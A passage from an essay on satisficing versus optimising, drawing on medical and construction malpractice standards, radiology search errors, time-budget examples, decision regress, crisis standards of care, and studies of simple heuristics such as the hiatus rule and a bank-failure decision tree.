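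The case for extra testing was stronger for Elisabeth Gates than for Helling. Gates was 54, severe short-sightedness doubled her risk, and her first pressure reading was borderline. Her doctor did not dilate her pupils for a better look or test her field of vision, though both procedures were cheap and safe. She returned twelve times over the next two years before the clinic found the glaucoma, and she ended up functionally blind. Her lawyers wanted jurors to consider the cost, ease, risks and reliability of the additional tests. A careful satisficer would make a similar calculation when deciding whether to examine one more thing.

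According to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*, another Washington case, the court later read "reasonably prudent" in a different statute as the legislature's endorsement of *Helling*. *Helling* has had little success elsewhere. The Healthcare Perspectives Blog notes that a comment on section 5 of the Restatement describes the decision as widely criticised and "anomalous".

### When the floor becomes a ceiling

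A professional who knows exactly what will keep her out of trouble may do that and no more. University doctors have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use methods that science had discredited than to depart from them. If the law equates good care with customary care, a doctor who tries something better takes the same kind of legal risk as one who does something worse, so she has a reason to match her colleagues' level and not try to exceed it.

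The new Restatement weakens this incentive, since peers may regard a well-founded innovation as competent even if few of them have adopted it. It also lets a doctor use her compliance with an authoritative guideline to support her defence, but doesn't let a patient use a guideline to establish a violation. This avoids making guidelines compulsory, though it gives doctors no legal reason to go beyond them.

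Some surgeons reject the idea of "good enough". In *What is good enough for a surgeon*, the orthopaedic surgeon Schenker (2020) describes a trainee who asked when she would be good enough. Schenker replied that the phrase doesn't really suit technical skill, and advised her to be a little better each day and to try hard not to repeat her mistakes.

This advice is about a whole career, so a surgeon can follow it and still satisfice in a single operation. When she is fixing a broken ankle, she has to stop adjusting the screws at some point, because every extra minute under anaesthetic carries some risk. She can stop when the bones are within the accepted tolerance, study the X-ray that evening, and aim for a tighter tolerance next time. Her threshold then rises with her skill because of her attitude, since the professional standard would not have required her to raise it.

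### Design errors worth 5 to 10% of the budget

In construction, lawyers have argued over whether a predictable amount of error should count as acceptable. *The Measure of Malpractice*, by Heisse and Jacobi, describes a theory that a mechanical engineer's side used in an arbitration. Its supporters say that no designer is perfect and that design errors on some projects, such as hospitals, routinely cost between 5% and 10% of the budget. They argue that the owner should therefore absorb that much, and that the designer should be found negligent only if the errors cost more. On a $40 million hospital with an allowance of 5%, the owner would pay for the first $2 million of errors.

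The construction lawyers Heisse and Jacobi reject the theory and found no published decision or treatise that supports it. Their main objection is that the cost of a mistake depends heavily on luck. Suppose an architect forgets to allow for snow on a school roof. If a colleague notices before building starts, correcting the drawings costs little. If the builders have already made the roof trusses, it costs much more, and if the roof collapses on a school day, the loss is enormous. The architect was equally careless in each case. Errors can also be expensive when nobody was careless. Design errors added $8 million to the cost of the John Hancock Building, although it met every building code and nobody seriously claimed that its designers had been careless.

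David Mockbee and Jud Jones defend a milder version, in which an expert must first establish that the designer breached the ordinary standard of care. The designer then owes only the damages above the allowance. Heisse and Jacobi reply with the example of a $1 million project with a 10% allowance, on which an architect, a structural engineer and a mechanical engineer each make mistakes costing $50,000. The first two use up the allowance and pay nothing, while the third pays in full because his mistakes came to light last. Heisse and Jacobi also worry that designers would stop aiming for an error-free design and try only to keep the damage under the limit, though they admit that a limit might encourage designers to fix mistakes quickly.

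Both sides accept that some errors are inevitable and that a sensible owner keeps money in reserve for them. Heisse and Jacobi would allow a threshold if the owner agreed to it in the contract, perhaps in return for a lower fee, but they object to a court imposing one without the owner's agreement. Even if the 5% to 10% figure is accurate, it describes typical practice, and turning it into an allowance makes typical practice the legal minimum. The custom rule protected lagging doctors in the same way. The ordinary standard of care applies to each piece of work, so an engineer can't offset errors in the roof with good work on the plumbing.

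### From "something found" to "everything checked"

A man falls off a ladder and has a chest X-ray. The radiologist sees a broken rib, which explains his pain, and moves on to the next patient without noticing a small shadow on his lung. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for failing to report a second abnormality after finding a first.

Her implicit threshold was to find something that explained the symptoms, and the rib met it. The house seller can stop once an offer meets his threshold because he is choosing only one buyer. But the patient needs to know about both the rib and the shadow, and finding the rib is no reason to think the shadow isn't there.

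A small calculation shows how much the stopping rule can matter. Suppose an X-ray has five regions, with an obvious fracture in one and a faint shadow in another. A radiologist looks at the regions in random order. When she looks at the right region, she always sees the fracture, but she sees the shadow only 80% of the time.

| Stopping rule | Reports the shadow | Reports both | Regions examined, on average |
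|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when something is found | 40% | never | 2.2 |
| Stop when everything is checked | 80% | 80% | 5 |

Requiring the radiologist to review all five regions doubles her chance of reporting the shadow and takes a little over twice as much looking. She is still satisficing, because she stops when she completes the list instead of studying the X-ray until she is certain she has missed nothing. The threshold now applies to how thoroughly she searches, so she can't end the search at an early find.

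Real misses may have other causes. A researcher could test for the effect by showing radiologists the same lung shadow with and without a broken rib elsewhere on the X-ray. If 80% reported the shadow when it was alone and 65% when the rib was broken too, the rib would account for the difference. Tracking the radiologists' eyes would help show whether they had stopped early or had looked at the shadow and dismissed it, which the percentages alone would not reveal. A full review helps a radiologist who stopped early, but may not help one who looked at the shadow and thought it harmless.

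A rushed radiologist can also tick off a region on the checklist that she has barely glanced at. To find out whether its checklist works, a hospital has to have a second radiologist reread a sample of the X-rays and count what the first one missed.

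## Can limits on time, money and computation set the threshold?

Defenders of satisficing also answer the charge of mediocrity by pointing out that improving one result usually takes effort away from others. The right threshold for a single task therefore depends on what else the same time, money or computing power has to cover. A hospital could have five people read every X-ray and miss very little, for example, but its patients would wait for weeks.

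### Three essays in twelve hours

A student has twelve hours left to write three essays that count equally. An essay she works on for t hours gets a mark of 100·t/(t + 2). She gets 50 for two hours' work, and each further hour adds less than the one before. The mark never reaches 100, however long she works.

| Hours on each essay | Marks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 67, 67, 67 | 200 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 75, 67, 50 | 192 |
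| 10, 1, 1 | 83, 33, 33 | 150 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 86, 0, 0 | 86 |

Raising the first essay from 67 to 83 lost the student a total of 67 marks on the other two. Her tenth hour on the first essay added about 1.5 marks, while a second hour on either of the others would have added 17. A tutor who saw only the first essay would still prefer the 83, and might think a student who stopped at 67 had settled for something mediocre.

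The even split does best because, after four hours on each essay, another hour would add the same marks to any of them. The house seller paid $2,000 for each offer, while a student who spends an hour on one essay gives up the marks that hour would have earned on another.

The stopping point of 67 depends on how much time she has, how many essays are due and how much each one counts, so it can't be worked out from a single essay. With six hours for the three essays she should stop at 50, and with twenty-four hours at 80. If a fourth essay is due and she still has twelve hours, she should stop at 60. If one of the three counts double, she should take that one to 73 and leave the others at 62.

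She can also get the threshold wrong. Here she works on each essay until it meets the threshold, then starts the next.

| Threshold | Marks | Total | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 6 |
| 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 180 | 3 |
| 67 | 67, 67, 67 | 200 | 0 |
| 75 | 75, 75, 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 80 | 80, 67, 0 | 147 | 0 |

A student who sets her threshold at 75 earns no more in total than one who sets it at 50, and takes twice as long. She has nothing to hand in for the third essay, while the other student has six hours left.

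The even split depends on diminishing returns. If she were writing three grant applications, each worthless until she had put in six hours, spending four hours on each would leave her with three useless drafts. In that case, she should finish two and skip the third.

### Settling for less in one place

David Schmidtz defends satisficing on these grounds in *Rationality Within Reason*. People have many goals, and the narrower ones often serve broader ones. A man may want better clothes because he wants a promotion, and the promotion because he cares about his career. Schmidtz calls the best outcome in one area of life a local optimum and the best life as a whole a global optimum. Someone who wants the global optimum can't pursue every local one, because the areas compete for her time, so she satisfices in many of them. Narveson (2009) gives the same advice in the subtitle of *Maxificing*,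 "If You Would Maximize, Then Satisfice!"

On this view, people create some of the limits themselves. A house buyer gives herself a month, a maximum price and a few neighbourhoods, because no outside fact determines how long she should search. She can then look for the whole month and take the best house she has seen, or take the first that meets a threshold. Schmidtz thinks the threshold suits people who know exactly what they want. Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it.

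Schmidtz allows that a buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that she was too pessimistic, raise her threshold and keep looking. But she has to stop at some point, because someone who moved to a better house every month would keep paying to move and never stay long enough to benefit from any one house.

### Is this just optimising with the costs included?

Many philosophers accept all of this but deny that it vindicates satisficing. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker points out that even self-proclaimed critics of satisficing allow a worse choice as a means to a larger optimum. He reserves the word "satisficing" for aiming at the good enough purely for its own sake. He classes Narveson's defence as a defence of "motivated submaximization", which means taking a lesser option because something else counts against the better one. The student who stops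 at 67 to save time for the next essay fits that description. *We Are Optimizers* adds that critics of optimising have defined it too narrowly. If satisficing can serve overall optimality, an optimal decision need not be perfect in every part.

Part of this dispute is about the word "satisficing". The student follows a satisficing procedure, since she works on an essay until it meets a threshold and then stops, but her motive is to get the highest total. The label hardly matters to the charge of mediocrity, because stopping at 67 is not a mediocre way to use twelve hours if it produces the best total.

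The objection has more force as a point about justification. If a threshold is right only when it matches the best allocation of effort, satisficing depends on optimising for its justification. In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this ideal an "optimally imperfect decision", in which the chooser refines her calculations until the cost of a little more refinement equals the expected gain. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, notes that Baumol and Quandt called this condition easy to formulate but presented no model of it. Few other economists had modelled it by 1996.

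A delivery driver with twenty stops, for example, can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. Better methods can find the best order for twenty stops quickly, but no known method stays fast in every case as the number of stops grows. Artinger and colleagues list itineraries, scheduling and capital budgeting among the tasks that can be too large for any person or computer to solve optimally.

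If T minutes of planning shorten the driver's round by 60·T/(T + 15) minutes, a perfect route would save her an hour, but she would have to plan forever to find it.

| Minutes spent planning | Minutes saved on the road | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 60 | 48 | −12 |

Her optimally imperfect decision is to plan for fifteen minutes and accept a route that saves half as much as the perfect one. More generally, Conlisk says that a chooser thinks until she has the perfect answer if thinking uses no resources, and follows a rule of thumb without deliberating if thinking uses too many. Between these extremes, her choice combines the rule of thumb, some deliberation and some luck.

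### What the seller would have to know

A real driver has no such table. Simon made this kind of objection about the house seller. A seller who already has a threshold needs to know only today's highest offer. But to compute the best threshold, as Simon showed in his appendix, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the probability of every offer in every later period. With sixty days left and ten price bands, the seller would need 600 probabilities before the first offer arrives.

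Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle" of utility maximisation, which again required estimating the costs and returns of further search. The seller in Simon's example starts high and adjusts, using "a more bumbling kind of rationality". He assumes a price at which he could certainly sell by some date. Simon granted that in the long run such adjustment might arrive at the optimal choice with search costs included, but the seller can use his rough threshold on the first day.

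An optimiser can answer that he can calculate from estimates instead of the true probabilities. He then has the exact optimum for a market he has partly assumed. Simon thought this could be sensible. He and three colleagues studied a factory that had to decide how much to produce when orders fluctuated, weighing the cost of holding stock against the cost of changing production and employment. The full problem required too much computation, so they assumed that all the costs followed quadratic formulas. This reduced the best policy to a simple linear rule that needed only the average sales expected, not how widely sales might vary. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory and, in Simon's words, "at best, satisfactory" for the real one.

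The alternative is to keep more of the real factory in the model and accept any plan that is good enough. Simon thought neither approach was better in general. Either way, limited computing power forces the planner to accept less than the true optimum, and calling the calculation "optimising" doesn't show how far short it falls.

### Deciding how long to decide

The driver could try to work out how long she ought to plan. But that also takes time, so she should first decide how long to spend on it, and that decision takes time too. Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. The sequence P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on never ends, and its answers need not converge. Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to choose would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Four decades later, Conlisk surveyed the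 field and found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail.

The regress undermines the idea of an optimally imperfect decision, because someone who can't solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. Schmidtz gives the example of a shopper who could compare toothpaste brands until further comparison was no longer worth the effort. To know when to stop, the shopper would need to know how likely a better brand is, and a tube of toothpaste doesn't justify that research.

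A defender who bases the threshold on limits of time, money and computation faces the same difficulty. She can't claim that these limits determine an exact figure, because nobody has finished the calculation, but she can make a rougher claim. If the driver guesses that she should plan for ten minutes, she nets fourteen minutes, one fewer than the maximum. Any guess between five and thirty minutes leaves the driver within five minutes of the best result. Working out the ideal planning time can therefore gain her at most five minutes over such a guess, and working out how long to spend on that calculation can gain her even less. Once the possible gain is smaller than the effort of looking for it, she may as well stop. Conlisk similarly advises economists doing practical work to study P and F(P) and, at least at first, neglect the rest.

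The stakes may not shrink in this way. A driver who guesses that she should plan for an hour loses twelve minutes a day, and she can't tell from a single morning that she has guessed badly. She can learn by planning for ten minutes a day this week and twenty minutes a day next week, then comparing the times. According to Conlisk, this kind of learning reaches the best level of effort only under delicate conditions: similar problems must keep coming up, the right amount of deliberation must stay the same from one to the next, and the chooser must find it. The delivery round may meet these conditions, but selling a house once in twenty years does not. The seller has to rely on other people's experience, and he may not know how similar their sales were to his.

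A rule of thumb can also make an early mistake less costly. The student could bring all three essays up to 50, then go round again and bring them to 60, then to 67. She would need to judge how good an essay was, but she wouldn't need the formula or even the number of hours she had. If someone called her away after nine hours, she would have three essays at 60, for a total of 180. Had she given the essays four hours each in turn, she would have had two at 67 and one at 33, for a total of 167. (Going back to an essay takes some time in practice, which counts against too many rounds.)

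The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". Intuition and rules of thumb end the regress because a person can use them without first calculating whether to. She can still judge them afterwards by their results. But if a critic asks why she goes round at 50, 60 and 67 rather than at 55 and 65, she can only answer that those steps have worked well enough.

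### Elster's demand

Jon Elster demanded that a theory of satisficing explain why the threshold is where it is. Dascal reports in *Rational-choice explanation* that Elster also criticised accounts of rationality that rely only on optimality and proposed satisficing as a better foundation.

Without such an explanation, the theory is too easy to defend. If a seller accepts $262,000, a theorist can say that his threshold was no higher than that, and if he refuses, that it was higher. Inferring the threshold from the choice makes the theory compatible with any choice, so it can't predict which one the seller will make. It also provides no way to distinguish a sensible threshold from a foolish one. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) describes Elster's distinction between "thin" theories of rationality, which work with a person's preferences and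 options, and "broad" theories, which also examine whether his beliefs and preferences are rational. A seller who sticks to an absurd threshold may be perfectly consistent, so only a broad theory provides grounds for criticizing him.

Budgets partly meet the demand, because we can use them to predict how thresholds will move. If limited time explains why the student stops at 67, she should stop near 50 when she has only six hours and near 80 when she has twenty-four. If she stops at 67 in all three cases, she has some other reason, perhaps that her brother got 67. An observer can test this without asking about her motives.

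Explaining the threshold by the number of hours also requires knowing the value of each task and how quickly it improves with effort, in units that allow comparison. The student can easily compare tasks by marks, but the Milwaukee playground managers had no such units, so they couldn't work out from their budget how well to maintain the swings.

Simon found that people in this position judge their decisions by smaller goals that they can measure. Nothing uniquely determines which goals they adopt, but the choice depends on their knowledge, experience and organisation, and sometimes on self-interest and the pursuit of power. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn reported how executives saw the main problems of a company in a business-school case. Sales and accounting executives pointed to sales, while manufacturing executives pointed to internal organisation. Each might have set a high threshold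 for his own department's work and a modest one for everyone else's.

A budget therefore explains a threshold only if we can also explain the budget, including how it divides resources between tasks. To explain it, Schmidtz would ultimately look to a person's life as a whole, where no wider set of goals competes for her time. But he offers no method for finding the best life, and he thinks there may not be one when deep values conflict.

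### When the budget is an excuse

An electrician works forty hours a week and needs eight hours to wire a kitchen and test every circuit. He accepts eight kitchens in one week, so he spends five hours on each and skips the tests. When a customer complains, he says that five hours was all he had. He caused that shortage by accepting three jobs too many, though he may have divided the forty hours as well as anyone could.

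The student's twelve hours raise the same question. Three marks of 67 are a good result if she spent the previous week nursing her father. If she spent it at the beach, they are still the best use of the twelve hours, but with twelve more she could have had three marks of 80. The charge of mediocrity then applies to her decision to leave only twelve hours for study. She might answer that the week at the beach was worth 40 marks to her, and she is entitled to that judgment because the marks are her own.

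The electrician can't give this answer, because other people bear the risk of fire. A self-imposed limit is easiest to defend when the person who sets it also bears the loss, as Schmidtz's house buyer does. When the loss falls on others, the person who sets the limit should be able to defend it to them before the work starts. If the electrician says, "I can do your wiring with proper tests in March or without tests this week," the customer has a choice that she wouldn't have if he told her afterwards that he was busy.

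It also matters who controlled the budget. An electrician whose employer booked the eight kitchens has a better excuse for running out of time, though he should still refuse to certify circuits he hasn't tested. The employer has no such excuse, because he could have booked fewer kitchens or hired a second electrician. If he says he couldn't afford a second electrician, he has to explain why he sold work he couldn't afford to do.

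### When the budget cannot meet the floor

Some thresholds stay fixed even when resources are short. Suppose the student needs at least 70 on an essay to pass it. Reaching 70 takes four hours and forty minutes, so passing all three essays would take fourteen hours, but she has only twelve. Spending four hours on each still gives the highest total, but she fails all three. If she spends just enough time on two essays to get 70 and the rest on the third, she gets 70, 70 and 57. She then passes two essays, and her total is only 3 marks lower.

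A student who is short of time can't lower the pass mark, because it exists to show other people what she has learned. She can choose which essay to fail, or she can ask for more time. The university could grant an extension, or it could change the pass mark for everyone if, for example, a flood had closed the library for a month.

Hospitals face this conflict in disasters. An intensive care unit with 12 nurses and a standard of one nurse for every two patients can take 24 patients. If 36 arrive, the unit can keep the standard and turn 12 away, or assign each nurse three patients and give everyone worse care. The best choice depends on how quickly care deteriorates as nurses take on more patients, and on what happens to those the unit turns away.

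American health authorities call the rules for such times "crisis standards of care". In 2009, during an influenza pandemic, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, defined them as a substantial change in usual operations and in the level of care hospitals can deliver, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster. A state government formally declares the change. Until then, hospitals are expected to keep care close to normal through measures such as postponing routine surgery, calling in extra staff and moving patients elsewhere. The committee also asked for rules that are fair, open to the public, consistent across patients and proportionate to the shortage.

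Idaho extended crisis standards to the whole state in September 2021, when patients with COVID-19 had filled its hospitals. St. Luke's, a large hospital system, had asked for the extension. An advisory committee met, and the director of the state health department made the decision.

There are good reasons for someone other than the treating doctor to make this decision when time allows. An exhausted doctor will find it hard to tell whether she is lowering the threshold because she must or because she is tired. Two doctors on the same corridor might also set different thresholds for patients with the same illness. Most importantly, the right level of care in one unit, like the right mark for one essay, depends on what is available for the rest, and a doctor sees only her own unit. If a hospital fifty miles away has twelve free beds and the nurses to staff them, the region can still meet the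 standard for all 36 patients, but only someone who can see both hospitals will know that.

A declaration should end when the shortage does, or the emergency level will become the usual one, as it did for the courier manager who lowered his target after every bad year. A declaration also doesn't establish how the shortage arose. If the hospital's directors had cut a third of its nurses the year before to save money, the nurse with three patients could fairly say that she had done what the staffing allowed, but the directors could not, because they had chosen the staffing.

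## Can a good-enough rule beat an attempt to find the best?

The delivery driver settled for an imperfect route only because planning took time. Artinger and colleagues go further, arguing that under uncertainty satisficing can give better results than methods that try to optimise, even without counting the effort it saves.

The claim that a good-enough rule can beat optimising doesn't extend to risk, where the probabilities are known. When the house seller knew how offers were distributed, a satisficer with the best threshold could match an optimiser but not beat him. But a seller who has to estimate the distribution from a dozen past sales may get it wrong, and so calculate a threshold that isn't the best one for the actual market.

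### What sixty customers can teach

A bookseller wants to send her catalogue only to customers who will buy from her again. She sells ten kinds of book. In general, 70% of customers who bought something in the last 90 days will return, and 30% of the others will, with two exceptions. Only 30% of people who recently bought a wedding planner return, while 70% of people who buy calendars do, even if they have been away for months. The bookseller doesn't know any of these percentages.

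She could use a single threshold and expect customers to return if they have bought within 90 days. Or she could look for the best prediction for each type of customer. She would sort past customers into twenty groups of equal size, by kind of book and by whether they bought within 90 days, and expect new customers to do what most past customers in their group did.

| Past customers in each group | Twenty-group rule: past customers it fits | Twenty-group rule: new customers it gets right | 90-day rule: new customers it gets right |
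|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 66% |
| 3 | 79% | 61% | 66% |
| 9 | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| 25 | 70% | 69% | 66% |

With three past customers in each group, she has sixty records. In a group where 70% of customers return, there is a 22% chance that at least two of her three did not, and she will then predict that no one in that group will return. The twenty-group rule fits her records well partly because it reproduces such chance results. The 90-day rule is always wrong about wedding planners and calendars, but it predicts better than the twenty-group rule until she has about nine past customers in each group.

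If she knew the true percentages, she would predict correctly for 70% of customers, and no rule could beat that. The 90-day rule also depends on a sensible threshold. If she set it at one day, she would count almost nobody as recent, expect almost nobody to return, and be right only about half the time.

Statisticians call the lasting error of the 90-day rule "bias" and the other rule's sensitivity to which customers happened to come in "variance". For a numerical forecast, the expected squared error is bias² + variance + noise, where noise is the unpredictable part. Suppose one forecast of weekly sales is two books too high on average and has a variance of 1. Its expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, plus noise. An unbiased forecast with a variance of 9 has a larger error of 9, plus noise. Under risk there is nothing to estimate, so the variance is zero and the unbiased calculation has the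 smaller error.

A rule can also be too simple. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example that Gigerenzer and Brighton based on London's daily temperatures in 2000. The true curve for the year was a cubic, which can bend twice, and the forecaster saw only thirty noisy observations of it. Very flexible curves fitted those observations best, but a cubic predicted the whole year best. A quadratic bends only once, so it was too simple to match the true curve. It predicted less well than the cubic but better than a curve that could bend nine times.

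### Returning customers and new businesses

Marketing managers do use rules like the bookseller's, which researchers call the "hiatus heuristic". According to Artinger and colleagues, Wübben and von Wangenheim set out in 2008 to show that a statistical model of buying habits was superior, but in purchase records from three industries, the managers' rule predicted new purchases as well as the model or better. Artinger, Gigerenzer and two others later tried the rule on 60 datasets from many fields. It was the best single method, ahead of logistic regression (which estimates a weight for each piece of information) and random forests (which combine many decision trees), although both could also use purchase frequency and anything else on record. The survey ranks the methods but doesn't give the size of the lead, so it is hard to tell how much a shop would gain.

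A rule that uses only one piece of information is as accurate as one that weighs everything if that piece outweighs all the rest combined. Suppose the correct weights for predicting a customer's return are 5 for a recent purchase, 2 for frequent purchases and 1 for large ones, with each weight added if the description fits the customer and subtracted if it doesn't. A recent customer who buys seldom and spends little scores 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the weighted rule predicts that she will return, just as a rule based on recency alone would. The smaller weights can never change the prediction, so estimating them only adds variance. Such patterns seem fairly common. In 2013, Şimşek examined 51 datasets, ranging from house prices to professors' salaries. In half of them, a weighted rule gave the same answer in 90% of comparisons as a rule that used only the first fact on which the options differed.

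A different simple rule, called tallying, counts facts without weighting them. Åstebro and Elhedhli used it in 2006 to pick out promising early-stage ventures. A venture passed if it had enough good attributes and few enough bad ones. The tally classified 83% of ventures correctly, against 79% for a linear model with estimated weights. However, accuracy may not be what an investor cares about. If 85 ventures in 100 fail, an investor who rejects all 100 is right 85% of the time but never backs a successful one.

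### Four questions about a bank

Aikman and colleagues studied 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006, leaving out China's. By their definition, 42 of them failed between 2007 and 2009, many surviving only because governments rescued them. The researchers built a short decision tree to identify vulnerable banks:

1. If the bank's capital is below 4.1% of its total assets (its leverage ratio), give it a red flag and stop.
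2. If its stock-market value is below 16.8% of its assets, weighted for risk, give it a red flag and stop.
3. If it has borrowed less than about $177 billion from other institutions and markets, give it a green flag and stop.
4. Give it a red flag if its loans exceed 1.4 times its deposits, and a green flag otherwise.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so it got a red flag at the first question. In a regression, its good scores on other measures might have offset the low ratio. The tree failed to flag the American bank Wachovia, which passed the leverage question and got a green flag at the last one. None of the four questions covered Wachovia's large holdings of risky mortgages, which contributed to its downfall.

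The full tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived. The leverage question alone caught 74% of failures and flagged 35% of survivors. The other three questions caught about three more failing banks but also raised about eleven more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a failing bank than to investigate a sound one.

The tree's accuracy depended on its leverage threshold. The median leverage ratio was 3.46% among the banks that failed and 4.69% among those that survived. A threshold of 3.46% would have missed about half the failures, and one of 4.69% would have flagged about half the survivors. The researchers compared thresholds across the whole range of ratios and kept the one with the best balance of hits and false alarms. So although the tree tests only whether a bank is good enough, the researchers optimised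 the threshold it uses.

Aikman and colleagues fitted the tree and a logistic regression to a random 70% of the banks, tested them on the remaining 30%, and repeated this 1,000 times. Artinger and colleagues write that a tree built by statistics beat the regression, and that a tree combining expert judgement with statistics beat both. Aikman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that trees and regression perform "comparably". The regression beat the statistical tree when both used the figure for market borrowing, and tended to lose when neither did. The combined tree did slightly better than the statistical one. Experts chose the order of its questions and which answers ended the search, while its thresholds came from the data.

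This test is weaker than it sounds because the experts designed their tree after the crisis, when they already knew how banks had failed, and the banks they held back for testing had gone through the same crisis. A regulator also cannot assume that the thresholds will work elsewhere. The leverage ratio was a poorer guide to American banks, which, unlike most of the others, already had to meet a legal limit on leverage. *Measure for measure*, a Bank of England study of British banks in 2007, fitted separate thresholds for large and small banks and found that the regulatory ratios matched the dangers to large banks better.

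### A floor under a sinking estimate

In a separate simulation, Aikman and colleagues examined how much capital a bank should hold against loans that companies might not repay. A bank using a complex method estimated the risk from the last five years of defaults. After a few quiet years, its risk estimates and capital requirement fell, much as the courier manager's target did. Losses then exceeded the bank's capital ten times as often as the method was meant to allow. Fixed percentages for broad classes of loan produced no such shortfalls on a typical portfolio, but they required about 50% more capital.

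The complex method improved with longer records, and needed about twenty years of data to work as intended. It also improved when a floor kept the estimated risk of each class from falling below half its historical average. With the floor, the shortfalls disappeared for all but the riskiest loans, and the method generally required less capital than the fixed percentages did. A regulator can therefore keep the detailed estimates and use a simple threshold to limit the damage when they are wrong.

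### What happens as data accumulate

Like the 90-day rule, other simple rules lose their lead as data grow. Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples* compared methods on 63 datasets, on subjects from medicine to sport. Each method had to judge which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two cities was larger. With very few past examples, tallying was generally the most accurate method. When the methods learned from half the objects in each dataset and were tested on the other half, tallying came last.

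| Method | How it decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights all the facts | 74.7% |
| CART | Learns a decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | Uses the most reliable fact on which the two differ | 74.3% |
| Single cue | Uses one fact only | 73.4% |
| Tallying | Counts the facts on each side | 72.5% |

The simple rules were only slightly less accurate. Using only one well-chosen fact reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Şimşek and Buckmann also calculated how quickly a person can learn which option a fact favors. If the city with a major football club is the larger of two cities 90% of the time, a person who sees one example and assumes the pattern will repeat is right about the next pair 82% of the time.

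The amount of data an optimising method needs varies enormously. Artinger and colleagues cite an investment study in which the standard optimising method needed about 250 years of share prices to beat an equal split among 25 assets. (They don't count the equal split as satisficing, because it involves no threshold or search.) In other fields the records already exist. The Federal Reserve (2025) fitted a logistic regression to 7,184 American community banks, of which 389 failed. That is more than nine times as many failures as the decision tree had to learn from.

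Much of the favourable evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Gigerenzer is an author of the survey, the bank study and the test on 60 datasets, and Şimşek and Buckmann worked at his institute in Berlin. The early customer study is stronger evidence because the researchers expected the opposite result. A separate group, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024), tested prediction methods in *PMLBmini* on 44 datasets with no more than 500 cases each. Elaborate machine learning often failed to do appreciably better than logistic regression. This supports using simple methods when data are scarce, but logistic regression weights all the facts, and threshold rules are supposed to beat methods that do that.

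Outside research on banks is also mixed. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, agrees that overly complex rules may be worse at preventing crises, but his argument is theoretical. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023), in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?*, tried various models on American banks from 2000 to 2018 and found that logistic regression and three machine-learning methods predicted failure best. They also concluded that international rules set minimum bank capital too low, which is the critic's complaint about thresholds.

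### Stopping at a fact and stopping at an option

The house seller stops looking at offers when one is good enough. The bank regulator stops asking questions about a bank, but still has to examine every bank on the list. Artinger and colleagues call both satisficing, because they define it as a search through options, or through facts about them, that ends at a threshold. In the narrower sense of stopping at the first good-enough option, only the seller satisfices. Some of the rules barely fit even the broad definition. Take-the-best, for example, has a threshold of zero, so any difference between two options ends the search.

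The forecasting tests are therefore weak evidence on whether to take the first acceptable flat or job. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tested these rules on questions with a correct answer because it was convenient, although most of the rules could also apply to choices that depend on preferences. A 1986 simulation by Witt comes closer, with firms that maximised expected profit competing against firms that set prices by satisficing and firms that learned by trial and error. Which firms survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and the optimisers did not dominate.

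Artinger and colleagues point out that the explanation from bias and variance is also limited because it assumes that past and future cases come from the same stable population. The bookseller meets that condition as long as her customers' habits stay the same. If a rival opens next door, old records may mislead her whichever rule she uses, and a 90-day threshold that suited last year's customers may be wrong for this year's.

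A defender of optimising can add that the bookseller should test both rules on customers whose records she has set aside, and keep the one that predicts better. Artinger and colleagues recommend such tests, and a person who runs one is trying to find the best rule. They reply that she can find only the best of the rules she has tried. She can't calculate the ideal balance of bias and variance, because she doesn't know the true process behind her customers' behaviour.

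Even so, the tests undermine one assumption behind the charge of mediocrity, that a person who ignores information or skips a calculation must get a worse result. With sixty records, the bookseller would lose accuracy by trying to be more precise. Moe can't use this defense, because he has nothing to estimate when he compares his five offers.

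## Do people with higher thresholds get better results?

The researchers who built the bank tree found its thresholds by trying a range of figures on old records. Few people choose a job or a flat that way. Most have a rough idea of what they want, which may be demanding or modest. Psychologists have studied whether people with demanding standards do better in two ways. Some compare people who describe themselves as wanting the best with people who say they are content with good enough. This shows how different people fare in real life, but it can't prove that their standards made the difference. Others give one group a high target and another a lower one, which can show whether the target affects results, though usually only in a short task.

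### A survey of thirteen statements

*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced the thirteen-item survey that most of the comparisons use. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). A high average score marks someone as a maximiser and a low one as a satisficer. One statement is "I never settle for second best." Others describe flicking through television channels while trying to watch one programme, writing several drafts of simple letters and struggling to pick a video to rent.

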